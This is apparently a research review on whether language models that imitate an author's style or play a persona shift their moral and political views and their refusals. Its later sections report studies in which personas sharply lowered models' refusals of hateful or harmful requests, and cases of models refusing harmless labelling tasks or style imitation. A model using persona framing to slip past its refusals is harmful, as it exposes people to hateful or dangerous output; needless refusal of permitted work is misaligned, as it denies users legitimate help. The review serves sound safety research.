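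Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. In a follow-up with three models, it reduced the share of emails with the right author in the top five from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suspect that samples on one topic show too little of a writer's range. This suggests that a test of whether a model takes on Tolstoy's values should use passages on several subjects rather than one.

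Zeng and Nini also used Enron emails and GPT-4o, one of the models in Wang and colleagues' study, but got nearly the opposite result. They gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, whether they were emails, text messages or tweets. The prompt hardly mattered, since a single sentence of instruction did about as well as a checklist of linguistic features or a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and picked the best by vote.

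Zeng and Nini point out that Wang and colleagues trained their own verifier instead of using an established one. Wang and colleagues' models also restated what the person had really written, while GPT-4o in Zeng and Nini's study restated a stranger's email, so the subject matter couldn't help it pass. That makes Zeng and Nini's design the stricter test of style. They found that one likely reason GPT-4o failed was that its vocabulary was more varied than that of the people it was imitating, who repeated their favourite words and phrases more often.

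Gupta and Ishihara left the content of the writing up to the models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a new review in a product category that the samples didn't cover. They used a simple prompt, which told the model to learn the style, and a more detailed one, which mentioned rhythm, vocabulary and tone and forbade copying sentences. The table shows how many of the generated reviews fell below the same-author threshold.

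| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the samples under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 matches when they compared the human reviewers' reviews with each other. In one review, Gemini reused a sentence regretting the purchase of a Proctor-Silex and changed only the product, to "the off-brand torture device". Claude copied very little, so Gupta and Ishihara think its results are closer to real imitation, but hardly any of its reviews passed. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* reports the same problem with two small open models, which scored well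 on style by reusing the sample's wording.

Copying could also make a model seem to have taken on an author's values when it hasn't. A model that copies sentences from a Tolstoy tract repeats the opinions in them, even if it would give its usual advice on any other subject. A tester should therefore count the sentences that the model's output shares with the samples, and ask the model about subjects the samples don't mention.

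The more a reviewer's own reviews resembled each other, the easier that reviewer was for five of the six models to imitate. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Gupta and Ishihara collected their texts in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Famous writers, by name only

In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked three models from 2024 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and for tweets in the style of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The prompts contained only the writer's name and a topic. A classifier trained on real and imitated texts told them apart with 90 to 97% accuracy. The imitations were often close to the originals in reading difficulty, but most were more predictable from word to word.

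This test is harder to pass than a same-author threshold, because a classifier trained to separate a person's texts from a model's may only learn to recognize the model's habits. An imitation could then fail even if it sounded more like Whitman than like any other poet.

Alsadhan also scored emotional tone from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), the closest any of these stylometric studies came to measuring values. Obama's real tweets had a median of 20, while the imitations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had medians of 97, 89 and 78. Alsadhan calls this a positivity bias and suspects that it comes from training on human ratings. The results for Trump complicate that explanation. His real tweets also had a median of 20, but GPT-4o's imitations scored 76 and Gemini's scored 3. Gemini's hopeful Obama and furious Trump look more like caricatures than the result of a general positivity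 bias. Tone also doesn't reveal an author's position, since a cheerful tweet about healthcare can support a bill or oppose it.

### Training on an author's books

Fine-tuning produces much better imitations. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each passage, the writers and models received the same 20 excerpts from one of 50 acclaimed authors, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain, and wrote up to 450 words. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not judge their own work, and both groups saw the author's original passage when judging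 style.

The trained writers clearly preferred the human imitations when the models had only a prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the test passages. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's prose. The trained writers preferred the fine-tuned models' imitations to the human ones.

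| Odds ratio for style (above 1 favours AI) | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 16.65 |

The odds ratios make the gap look larger than it was. They divide the odds of picking the AI by the odds of picking the human, so 8.16 means a trained writer picked the AI about 74% of the time, and 0.16 means about 29%.

For 29 of the 30 authors, the AI did better on style against the human imitators after fine-tuning than before. However, readers never compared prompted and fine-tuned passages directly, and the prompted passages came from three models rather than one. The researchers checked the passages for text copied from the books and found none, so copying doesn't explain the improvement. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

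Tony Tulathimutte, a novelist known for transgressive humour, was harder to imitate. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon says that such humour is hard to reproduce "without becoming generic or sanitized". Dhillon also mentions that Tulathimutte has written few books, although the study found almost no relation between the amount of training text and the quality of the imitation. If sanitising is the problem, part of Tulathimutte's style depends on a willingness to offend, and a model that still avoids offence as an assistant would will also get his prose wrong.

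### Whether anyone recorded opinions

None of these studies scored moral or political stances, and three of them fixed the content in advance to compare style fairly.

| Study | What determined the content | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A summary of the person's real text | Authorship, style features, AI detection |
| Zeng and Nini | A text by someone else | Authorship |
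| Chakrabarty and colleagues | A detailed description of the passage | Readers' choices on style and quality |
| Alsadhan | The model's own choice, within a topic | Human or AI authorship, tone, readability |
| Gupta and Ishihara | The model's own choice, within a product category | Distance from the samples, copied wording |

Gupta and Ishihara's reviews would be the easiest to reuse for a study of values, or at least of opinions. Each model had to supply its own verdict on the product, so researchers could check whether imitating a harsh reviewer led to harsher verdicts on unrelated products.

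Another experiment tested form and views together. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3, a now very old model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four answers per question from the model without picking the best. They then asked 425 participants to find Dennett's answer among the five. Experts on his work beat chance, but by much less than the researchers had expected. An expert could have rejected an answer for its views or its phrasing, and the score doesn't separate the two. The result suggests that the model often got both close enough to mislead experts, at least on subjects that Dennett had written about.

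People can also find a voice convincing when the views are wrong. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered audience questions from the BBC's *Question Time* as if it were the public figures who had appeared on the programme. The news site 404 Media reports that the dataset covered 112 speakers, that the prompts included Wikipedia biographies, and that 948 people in the UK rated the answers. The raters found the impersonations more authentic than the real answers. Yet according to The Decoder, another news site, they rated about half of the AI answers as dissimilar to what the person had really said and only a third as similar. A rating of authenticity therefore can't replace a check of the views themselves. The real speakers were on television and had no time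 to polish their answers, which may explain some of the model's advantage.

### Famous authors and private ones

A language model learns about a famous author from what others have written as well as from the author's own prose. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being (2025)* observes that language models encode the world's philosophical literature in "both primary and secondary texts", along with popular articles and informal commentary. The same presumably holds for novelists. A model's training data includes Tolstoy's novels and tracts, and also a century of criticism explaining his views on prisons. For an Amazon reviewer, the model may have only the three reviews in the prompt.

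The name "Tolstoy" could therefore change the model's advice even if the model imitates his sentences badly. The model could recommend forgiveness in ordinary chatbot prose, because Tolstoy's opinions are easier to summarise than his rhythm. The imitation of his sentences is also harder to interpret because a model may have memorised a famous person's writing during training, as Zeng and Nini warn.

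Samples from a private writer avoid both problems, but prompted models have failed to imitate private writers in the stricter tests. If a model is given such samples and its advice stays the same, perhaps style carries no values, or perhaps the model never picked up the style. Fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations, but Chakrabarty and colleagues used it on acclaimed authors, whose reputations the model already knew. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on a large body of neutral prose by an unknown writer with strong, known opinions, confirm with stylometry that it imitates the writer's style, and then ask it about the stolen laptop.

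## Do moral and political views change when a model speaks as someone else?

Researchers have rarely studied a model's imitation of style together with its opinions. Searches of papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment in which researchers told a model to write "in the style of" a named author and then scored its answers to moral or political questions. In the closest work, researchers build personas from real people's speeches and interviews. In most of the rest, they assign the model a character and ask what that character thinks.

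### Executives rebuilt from their own words

In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) wanted to study the moral decisions of chief executives without recruiting any. They picked 25 people who had run pharmaceutical or biotechnology companies and collected their interviews, their addresses in annual reports, and news articles that quoted or mentioned them. They used a program called MoralStrength to score each text from 0 to 10 on the five moral foundations, based on its words.

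The researchers then used an OpenAI model to build four versions of each executive. The first had only the person's age, gender, education and career. The second could also search the person's texts, the third also had the moral scores, and the fourth had both. Each version filled in the MFQ, and the researchers compared its answers with the executive's MoralStrength scores.

The table shows the correlations across the 25 executives. A value near 1 means executives whose texts scored high on a foundation also had personas that scored high on it. With only 25 people, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be chance.

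| What the model had | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education, career | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The executive's texts | −0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Moral scores | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Moral scores and texts | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The texts alone did no better than a few lines of biography, and adding them to the scores made the match worse. The version given only the scores did well on four of the five foundations, but those scores were the numbers it was supposed to match. Even so, its care scores were off by an average of two points out of ten, so it got the executives' order partly right but not their levels.

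The study in the second row is the closest to author imitation. It suggests that people's prose doesn't carry their values into a model, but it can't establish this because no real executive took the questionnaire. The comparison relies instead on MoralStrength's scores for the words in the same texts, and MoralStrength is inaccurate. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) found that it matched human annotators' labels on only 1,199 of 80,700 texts, while two newer tools matched on more than 10,000. The executives also hardly differed on some foundations. Their median loyalty scores all fell between 6.16 and 6.87, so there was very little difference for the model to reproduce.

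The texts did have some effect on the answers. On loyalty, the gap between persona and MoralStrength score varied much more from one executive to the next when the model had the texts (a variance of 2.17) than when it had only the biography (0.59). The MoralStrength scores were the same in both cases, so the extra variation must come from the personas' answers. Some of it may be noise, since the researchers ran the model at a temperature of 1.0, which allows a good deal of randomness. But the texts may also have changed the answers in ways that had little to do with the executives' values.

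In the last part of the study, Garzon-Vico and colleagues built 181 virtual executives from moral scores and gave them six dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five. In an earlier study of 307 people, those who put more weight on care approved less of such sacrifices, with a correlation of −0.21. Among the virtual executives, that correlation was close to zero, and no moral foundation had a correlation stronger than 0.07, positive or negative. The researchers conclude that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning with less emotional force, though they note that most of the differences from the human sample could be due to chance. A simpler explanation is that the moral profile influenced how the model filled in the questionnaire but barely affected its judgments about such sacrifices.

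Imitations of politicians can be checked more reliably than imitations of executives because politicians' votes are on record. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models playing real members of the parliament sometimes drew on details of the politician's life and argued plausibly for a position the politician hadn't taken in the vote.

### Wording without a persona

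In the executive study, the prompt told the model to embody the person. Other researchers have changed only the words a model reads before it answers.

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both now very old. They put a random passage of dialogue from a book before the questionnaire, and the scores were relatively stable across 50 such passages. Prompts written to bring out a particular moral foundation did shift GPT-3's scores, and also changed how much it offered to give to charity.

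Kovač and colleagues found statistically significant shifts from equally irrelevant context, though such shifts can be small. Author inference doesn't predict much of a shift here, because one page of dialogue by an unknown novelist is weak evidence about who is writing. Different pages may also cause shifts in different directions.

Politically loaded vocabulary has a clearer effect. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models' stances differed between the two wordings by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction associated with the term. The wording reversed which side a model supported in 16.9%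 of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Adding a loaded premise, such as the claim that immigrants put pressure on public services, had a larger effect of 1.14 points, but a premise is an argument rather than a choice of words.

Nobody told these models to adopt a persona or mentioned anyone's politics, so a columnist's usual vocabulary might also influence a model that has just read or written a page of it. But the terms came from the person asking the question, so the models may have been agreeing with the user rather than inferring what kind of writer uses them. The choice of term also affects more than style. Calling someone an "illegal immigrant" changes how the person is described, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues treat that change as part of the political signal they were testing.

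### Assigned characters

Costa and colleagues, who gave the MFQ to 15 models playing 100 characters, also define two measures that a test of author imitation could reuse:

moral robustness: R = 1 / (average of σ over all personas and questions)

moral susceptibility: S = average of τ over all questions

Both use the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. For one persona and one question, σ is the standard deviation of the model's ten ratings. For one question, τ is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings.

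If a model plays only a priest and a gambler, and we ask each ten times whether chastity is an important virtue, the priest might always answer 5 and the gambler always 1. Then σ is 0 for both and τ is 2, so the model is perfectly robust and also highly susceptible. "Robust" means only that the model plays a given character the same way every time, so a robust model may still adopt the character's morals completely.

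| Family | Models tested | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

A robustness of 108 means repeated ratings typically varied by less than 0.01 points, and a robustness of 3.3 means they varied by about 0.3. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which allows little randomness. When they raised the temperature for the GPT models, robustness fell quickly and the models became harder to tell apart. Susceptibility differed much less between models. The most susceptible, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 1.6 times as high as GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout, which nearly tied for the lowest score.

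Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training determines robustness, because robustness depends heavily on which company made the model, and that pre-training determines susceptibility, because all the companies train on similar text. The first conclusion has good support, since model family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale). The second has weaker support, because family still accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and with only 15 models the researchers couldn't tell whether that was due to chance. If they are right, current safety training teaches a model to play each character more consistently without making it less willing to take on the character's morals.

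Some values moved more than others. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was about 0.6 for care and fairness and about 0.9 for loyalty, authority and purity, probably partly because care and fairness started closer to the top of the scale. Playing a role could also move the same value in either direction, depending on the character. Persona 25 more than doubled the average purity score, while persona 86 roughly halved it, to 1.02.

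### Which traits matter most

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested which parts of a persona change a model's moral judgement. They used 131 disputes on which human judges were evenly split, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They created 500 personas by randomly combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Speaking as each persona, a model rated who was to blame on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the other people).

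A persona's political ideology and personality had the largest effects on how it assigned blame. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most, while social class made no significant difference. In three of the four models, every group of personas blamed the narrator more than the other people on average, so the persona changed how severe the judgement was but not who received more blame. The fourth model, Qwen3, blamed the other people more often.

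These results partly reflect how closely each trait is tied to values. Telling a model that it is authoritarian comes close to telling it to be strict, while telling it that it is 40 years old gives it almost no information about who started the quarrel. A name like Tolstoy resembles an ideology more than an age because it implies particular values.

The researchers also varied the point of view. GPT-4o gave an average rating of 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. For Llama 4 Maverick, the averages were 3.83 and 2.28. A shift of about 1.5 points on a five-point scale is large, and it came from changing sides in the quarrel rather than from adopting new moral principles. Prose writers also choose a point of view, so a model imitating an author who always narrates from the side of the accused might go easier on the boy who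 took the laptop for that reason alone.

Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. The models assigned higher probability to their ratings at the end of a debate than at the start, whether or not the ratings had changed.

### From moral values to political positions

A persona's moral values can also change its answers about economics and government. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a filled-in moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected a single value, such as authority. The models then took the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to place a person on two axes, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

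The researchers varied whose opinion the model had to give. In one version, the questionnaire described the model's own morality. In another, it described a voter, and the model played a political strategist choosing the answers that would appeal to that voter. The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each value. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or towards authoritarianism.

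| Value | Own opinion, economic | Own opinion, social | Strategist, economic | Strategist, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −7.4 | −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −8.4 | −5.6 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | +1.9 | +8.3 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | +3.6 | +9.3 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | +1.2 | +7.1 |

These numbers measure the gap between the effects of two opposite instructions, so they are larger than the shift either instruction causes from a model's default. The models were also only prompted, not fine-tuned.

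The shifts were smaller when the model gave its own opinion, perhaps because its default values limited the change. But the size of the shift also depends on how directly the prompt states the value. When the researchers dropped the questionnaire and told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected authority, the social shift was 9.1, almost as large as for the strategist.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models with people, though only on two ethical theories. People who leaned towards utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the greatest overall benefit, were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than people who leaned against it. The corresponding shifts in the models were 2.4 and 2.0 points when giving their own opinion, and 3.5 and 4.6 points when answering as strategists. Some exaggeration is expected, because the models received a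 profile that endorsed utilitarianism on every item, while the people only leaned towards or against it.

A model that infers an author's politics from his morals could misrepresent Tolstoy. He preached chastity, which the MFQ counts under purity, but he rejected the authority of the state. In these models, endorsing purity went with a large move towards authoritarianism. A model that picked up Tolstoy's concern with purity and followed this pattern would wrongly present him as a supporter of the police.

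### Rewriting someone else's text

In all these studies, researchers asked a model for new answers. Greco and colleagues instead tested what happens to the morality of an existing text. They gave 12 small open models 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and pieces of news, and told them to revise, rewrite or continue each one. They didn't ask the models to imitate any author's style.

A classifier scored how strongly each text expressed the five foundations, from 0 to 1, before and after the change. The researchers then calculated two shifts:

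strength shift = average over the five foundations of φ(score after) − φ(score before)

order shift = pairs of foundations that changed order / 10

The function φ gives extra weight to changes around 0.5, the classifier's threshold for counting a foundation as present. With this weighting, the strength shift ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The order shift is a fraction out of ten because five foundations form ten pairs.

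| Task | Strength shift | Order shift |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |

Rewriting a text barely changed the overall strength of its moral language, although it changed the order of one to three pairs of moral foundations. Continuing a text made the moral language much stronger. Even when the original had no moral content, the models tended to add some, mostly about authority and loyalty. This supports using the restyled answer as a control in the clean test.

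Asking a model to rewrite the advice in Tolstoy's style might have a larger effect than asking for an ordinary rewrite, because preaching is part of how he wrote. When Greco and colleagues told the models to make any moral dimension in the text more explicit, the rewrites shifted strength by 0.19 to 0.72.

The classifier also can't detect which side a text is on, because it counts each virtue and its opposite, such as care and harm, as one category. "Report him, or he will hurt someone else" and "Don't report him, prison will hurt him" could both score high on care. A rewrite that reversed the advice to the neighbour could therefore have a strength shift of zero.

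### How far the answers can be trusted

Small changes in a question can shift a model's moral answers as much as a weak persona does. When Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the two possible answers, Llama 4 Maverick's average rating moved from 2.71 (mildly blaming the narrator) to 3.05 (neutral). According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change which people a chatbot chose to save in a self-driving car dilemma.

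Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes" to logically identical dilemmas. In the laptop case, such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report him?" and "Should I let it go?" A tester who asked only the first question under the default and only the second under the Tolstoy prompt would see an apparent value shift caused entirely by the wording. Asking both questions in every condition and averaging the results is safer.

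Free-text answers avoid some of these problems, but someone has to decide what counts as agreement. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), a study of liberal and conservative personas, sometimes gave the model a message saying that the user wanted to do something controversial. The study scored practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge, so help given without approval of the plan would still count as endorsement.

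Personas also bring in stereotypes. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes "group flattening", the tendency of models to give stereotypical answers when they speak for minority groups. It cites research in which models sometimes sounded more like outsiders' ideas of a group than like its members. *MillStone* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models told to take a perspective gave more erratic answers than people, even with carefully optimised prompts. In that work, a model that agreed with a culture on some issues didn't reliably agree with it on others. A few answers that matched Tolstoy's views on punishment therefore wouldn't show that a model had also adopted his views on marriage or property.

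### Obedience and leakage

Even perfectly stable answers wouldn't show whether imitating a style changes a model's values, because most of these prompts ask directly for the persona's opinion. Costa and colleagues began their prompts with "You are roleplaying as the following persona", and Garzon-Vico and colleagues added "Do not incorporate your own opinions". If you ask a friend to fill in a survey as her grandmother would, and her answers become more religious, you learn that she knows her grandmother and is willing to play along, but not whether imitating her grandmother's way of speaking would change what she herself believes or recommends.

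A model that gives a persona's opinions on request is following an instruction. Leakage from style would mean that the opinions changed when the user had asked only for prose in a certain style. Even a model that kept style and values completely separate should answer as a priest when told to, so the large shifts in the persona studies are not evidence for author inference.

In the executive study, the model was explicitly told to adopt someone's values, and the texts alone still didn't produce a match. If the study's measure was at all accurate, a model that reads the same kind of texts without that instruction is even less likely to end up with the right person's values, though it might end up with someone else's.

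The experiment with contested terms comes closest to showing leakage, since the models' stances changed without any request for a different opinion. A researcher could turn it into a test of style by having a model imitate a columnist whose samples use one side's terms but argue for nothing, then asking it about immigration in neutral words. Because the question would be the same whichever side's terms the columnist used, a shift towards the columnist's side couldn't come from agreeing with the user's wording.

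## Do refusals change?

A chatbot that imitates an author can decline several different things, so scoring its refusals takes more than recording whether it helped or declined. Suppose the neighbour with the stolen laptop asks for a letter threatening to break the boy's arm, in the style of Louis-Ferdinand Céline, a French novelist who also published antisemitic pamphlets. The chatbot may decline to imitate Céline at all, copy his prose but decline to voice his hatred of Jews, or do the imitation but decline to write the threat.

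A chatbot that refuses to imitate Céline hasn't yet taken on his style, so its refusal isn't evidence about whether it would also take on his values. A chatbot that agrees to voice his antisemitism may only be depicting him. The threatening letter, however, would frighten a real boy in any style, so if the chatbot refuses to write it in its usual voice but agrees in Céline's, the imitation has changed what it is willing to do. Depicting a view is harder to separate from doing harm when someone wants a hateful monologue in order to post it, since voicing the view is then the harmful act.

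### Declining to copy the author

In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing to write like named authors. On 15 July, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots based on 35 responses. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), ChatGPT at that point refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. Perplexity also refused to imitate living authors. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot imitated them but added caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini imitated them without caveats.

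By 27 July, the technology site Ars Technica had found ChatGPT declining to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway too. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (2026), published a day later, describes a request for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie. ChatGPT replied that her works "are still under copyright" and offered an original story with similar characteristics. Engadget therefore considers the reply more of a disclaimer than a firm refusal.

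OpenAI hasn't explained the change, but the likely reason is the copyright lawsuits it is fighting against authors and publishers. Its published rules for its models contained no such rule for text. US copyright law protects particular wording rather than style, though a close enough imitation can still infringe. The Next Web infers that OpenAI moved the line from living authors to authors still in copyright. That fits Christie, who died in 1976, but not Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels are out of copyright. SAYS's undated *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate the Malaysian novelist Ahadiat Akashah but still imitated three other living Malaysian writers. No simple rule about death or copyright explains all these cases, so a tester has to try each author.

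The latest dated report, *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT* (Fierro Rodríguez, 2026), appeared in a Spanish magazine on 24 August and describes the restriction as covering every writer, living or dead. Searches found no later report that OpenAI had kept or dropped it, so the policy may have changed again since.

When ChatGPT refuses to imitate an author, the main problem for anyone testing whether style brings values with it is what ChatGPT writes instead. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a request for John Steinbeck's style. ChatGPT declined and then, without being asked, wrote a 750-word story set in the Depression, built from qualities such as "economic hardship" and "social inequality". The story kept Steinbeck's concerns without his voice. If ChatGPT did the same with Tolstoy, a scorer who mistook the substitute for an imitation would attribute to Tolstoy's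 style an effect that came from his reputation.

Refusals can also hide a real effect. In the clean test, the invented averages were 1.2 by default and 3.1 in Tolstoy's style, a shift of 1.9. If the model had refused to imitate Tolstoy in 8 of the 20 replies and given its default advice instead, the average would fall to (8 × 1.2 + 12 × 3.1) / 20 = 2.34 and the measured shift to 1.14, even though the other 12 replies were the same. A tester should therefore report the share of refusals and measure the shift both with and without them.

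ChatGPT refused when Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, asked it to rewrite an opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style, so the control in which a model restyles its finished answer may also be refused. Prompts that describe a style without naming anyone are less affected. Because ChatGPT's behaviour changed within two weeks, results from June and August may not be comparable even with identical prompts. Using an open model with saved weights avoids that problem.

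### Declining to voice objectionable views

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurements. The researchers gave 90 personas, most of them historical figures, to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and told it to copy each persona's writing style and word choice. They then asked it to comment on countries, religions, professions and other groups, usually to say something bad about them. They used an automatic classifier to score the comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and also estimated how likely the model was to answer such requests.

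| Persona | Probability of answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Businesspeople | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Journalists | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Dictators | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| "A bad person" | 0.96 | 0.62 |

ChatGPT answered much more often when it was assigned personas from any of the groups of real people, while the persona "a good person" made almost no difference. The toxicity figures are harder to interpret because the researchers generated five responses for each persona and target and kept the highest score. A persona that answers four times out of five has more chances to produce a high score than ChatGPT without a persona, which answers once in eight, so part of the rise in toxicity may come from the drop in refusals. When ChatGPT only had to continue a phrase, toxicity rose much less, from an average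 of 0.09 without a persona to 0.16 for dictators.

The instruction both asked for a style and named a person, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the name. The views also weren't necessarily the person's own. Asked about a profession as Muhammad Ali, ChatGPT ranted about people who spend all day scrolling through social media, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that such output could defame the person it imitates. Journalists scored almost twice as high as businesspeople, which probably reflects the model's stereotype of an opinionated columnist more than anything particular journalists have written.

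Newer models refuse more often but still respond to personas. *PersonaHate* (2026), a study of synthetic hate speech for research, reports refusal rates for three models from 2024 and 2025. Each model received 3,400 requests with personas and 3,400 without.

| Model | Refused without a persona | Refused with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
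| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

GPT-4o-mini lost most of its refusals and Claude 3 Haiku lost about one in eight, so the effect of a persona depends heavily on the model. The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "as an AI", but a model in character might decline in the character's own words. If a model imitating Tolstoy refused on Christian grounds, for example, the search could count the reply as compliance. The real drop may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, and a test of author imitation needs a person or another model to read the replies.

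### Declining a harmful request

To find out whether a persona changes what a model refuses, researchers have to ask the persona for help with something harmful that is unrelated to its opinions. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. The questions came from a test that pairs harmful requests, such as how to kill a neighbour, with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script (stop a program).

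At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more harmful questions than the same models without one, but they also refused more harmless ones. Among the types of question the researchers examined closely, discrimination was the only one where models with a persona didn't answer harmful questions more often. This is some evidence against treating a model's readiness to voice hateful views as a sign that all its other limits have weakened too.

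The researchers then continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and manner of speaking, and their rate of refusing harmful questions rose towards its usual level. They lost the character faster in conversations about everyday tasks than in interviews about the character's life. During the interviews, they also became more likely to refuse harmless questions over time. A test that asks one question at the beginning of a chat may therefore overstate how much imitation weakens refusals later in the chat, and understate how often the model refuses harmless requests.

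These characters each had a name and a description, so the study concerns role-play rather than prose style. But it suggests a useful check for author imitation, which is to measure both style and refusals at several points in the same conversation. If the model still writes in the author's style after its usual refusals return, the style can't be what weakened them.

Some personas make a model stricter rather than weakening its limits. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. The increase is unsurprising, because telling a model that its job is safety is close to telling it to refuse.

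A persona can also provoke refusals that have nothing to do with harm. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, then asked them to label texts as polite, offensive or logically consistent. There was no good reason to refuse any of these tasks. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. The newest Qwen models almost never refused. Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time with a persona and almost never without one.

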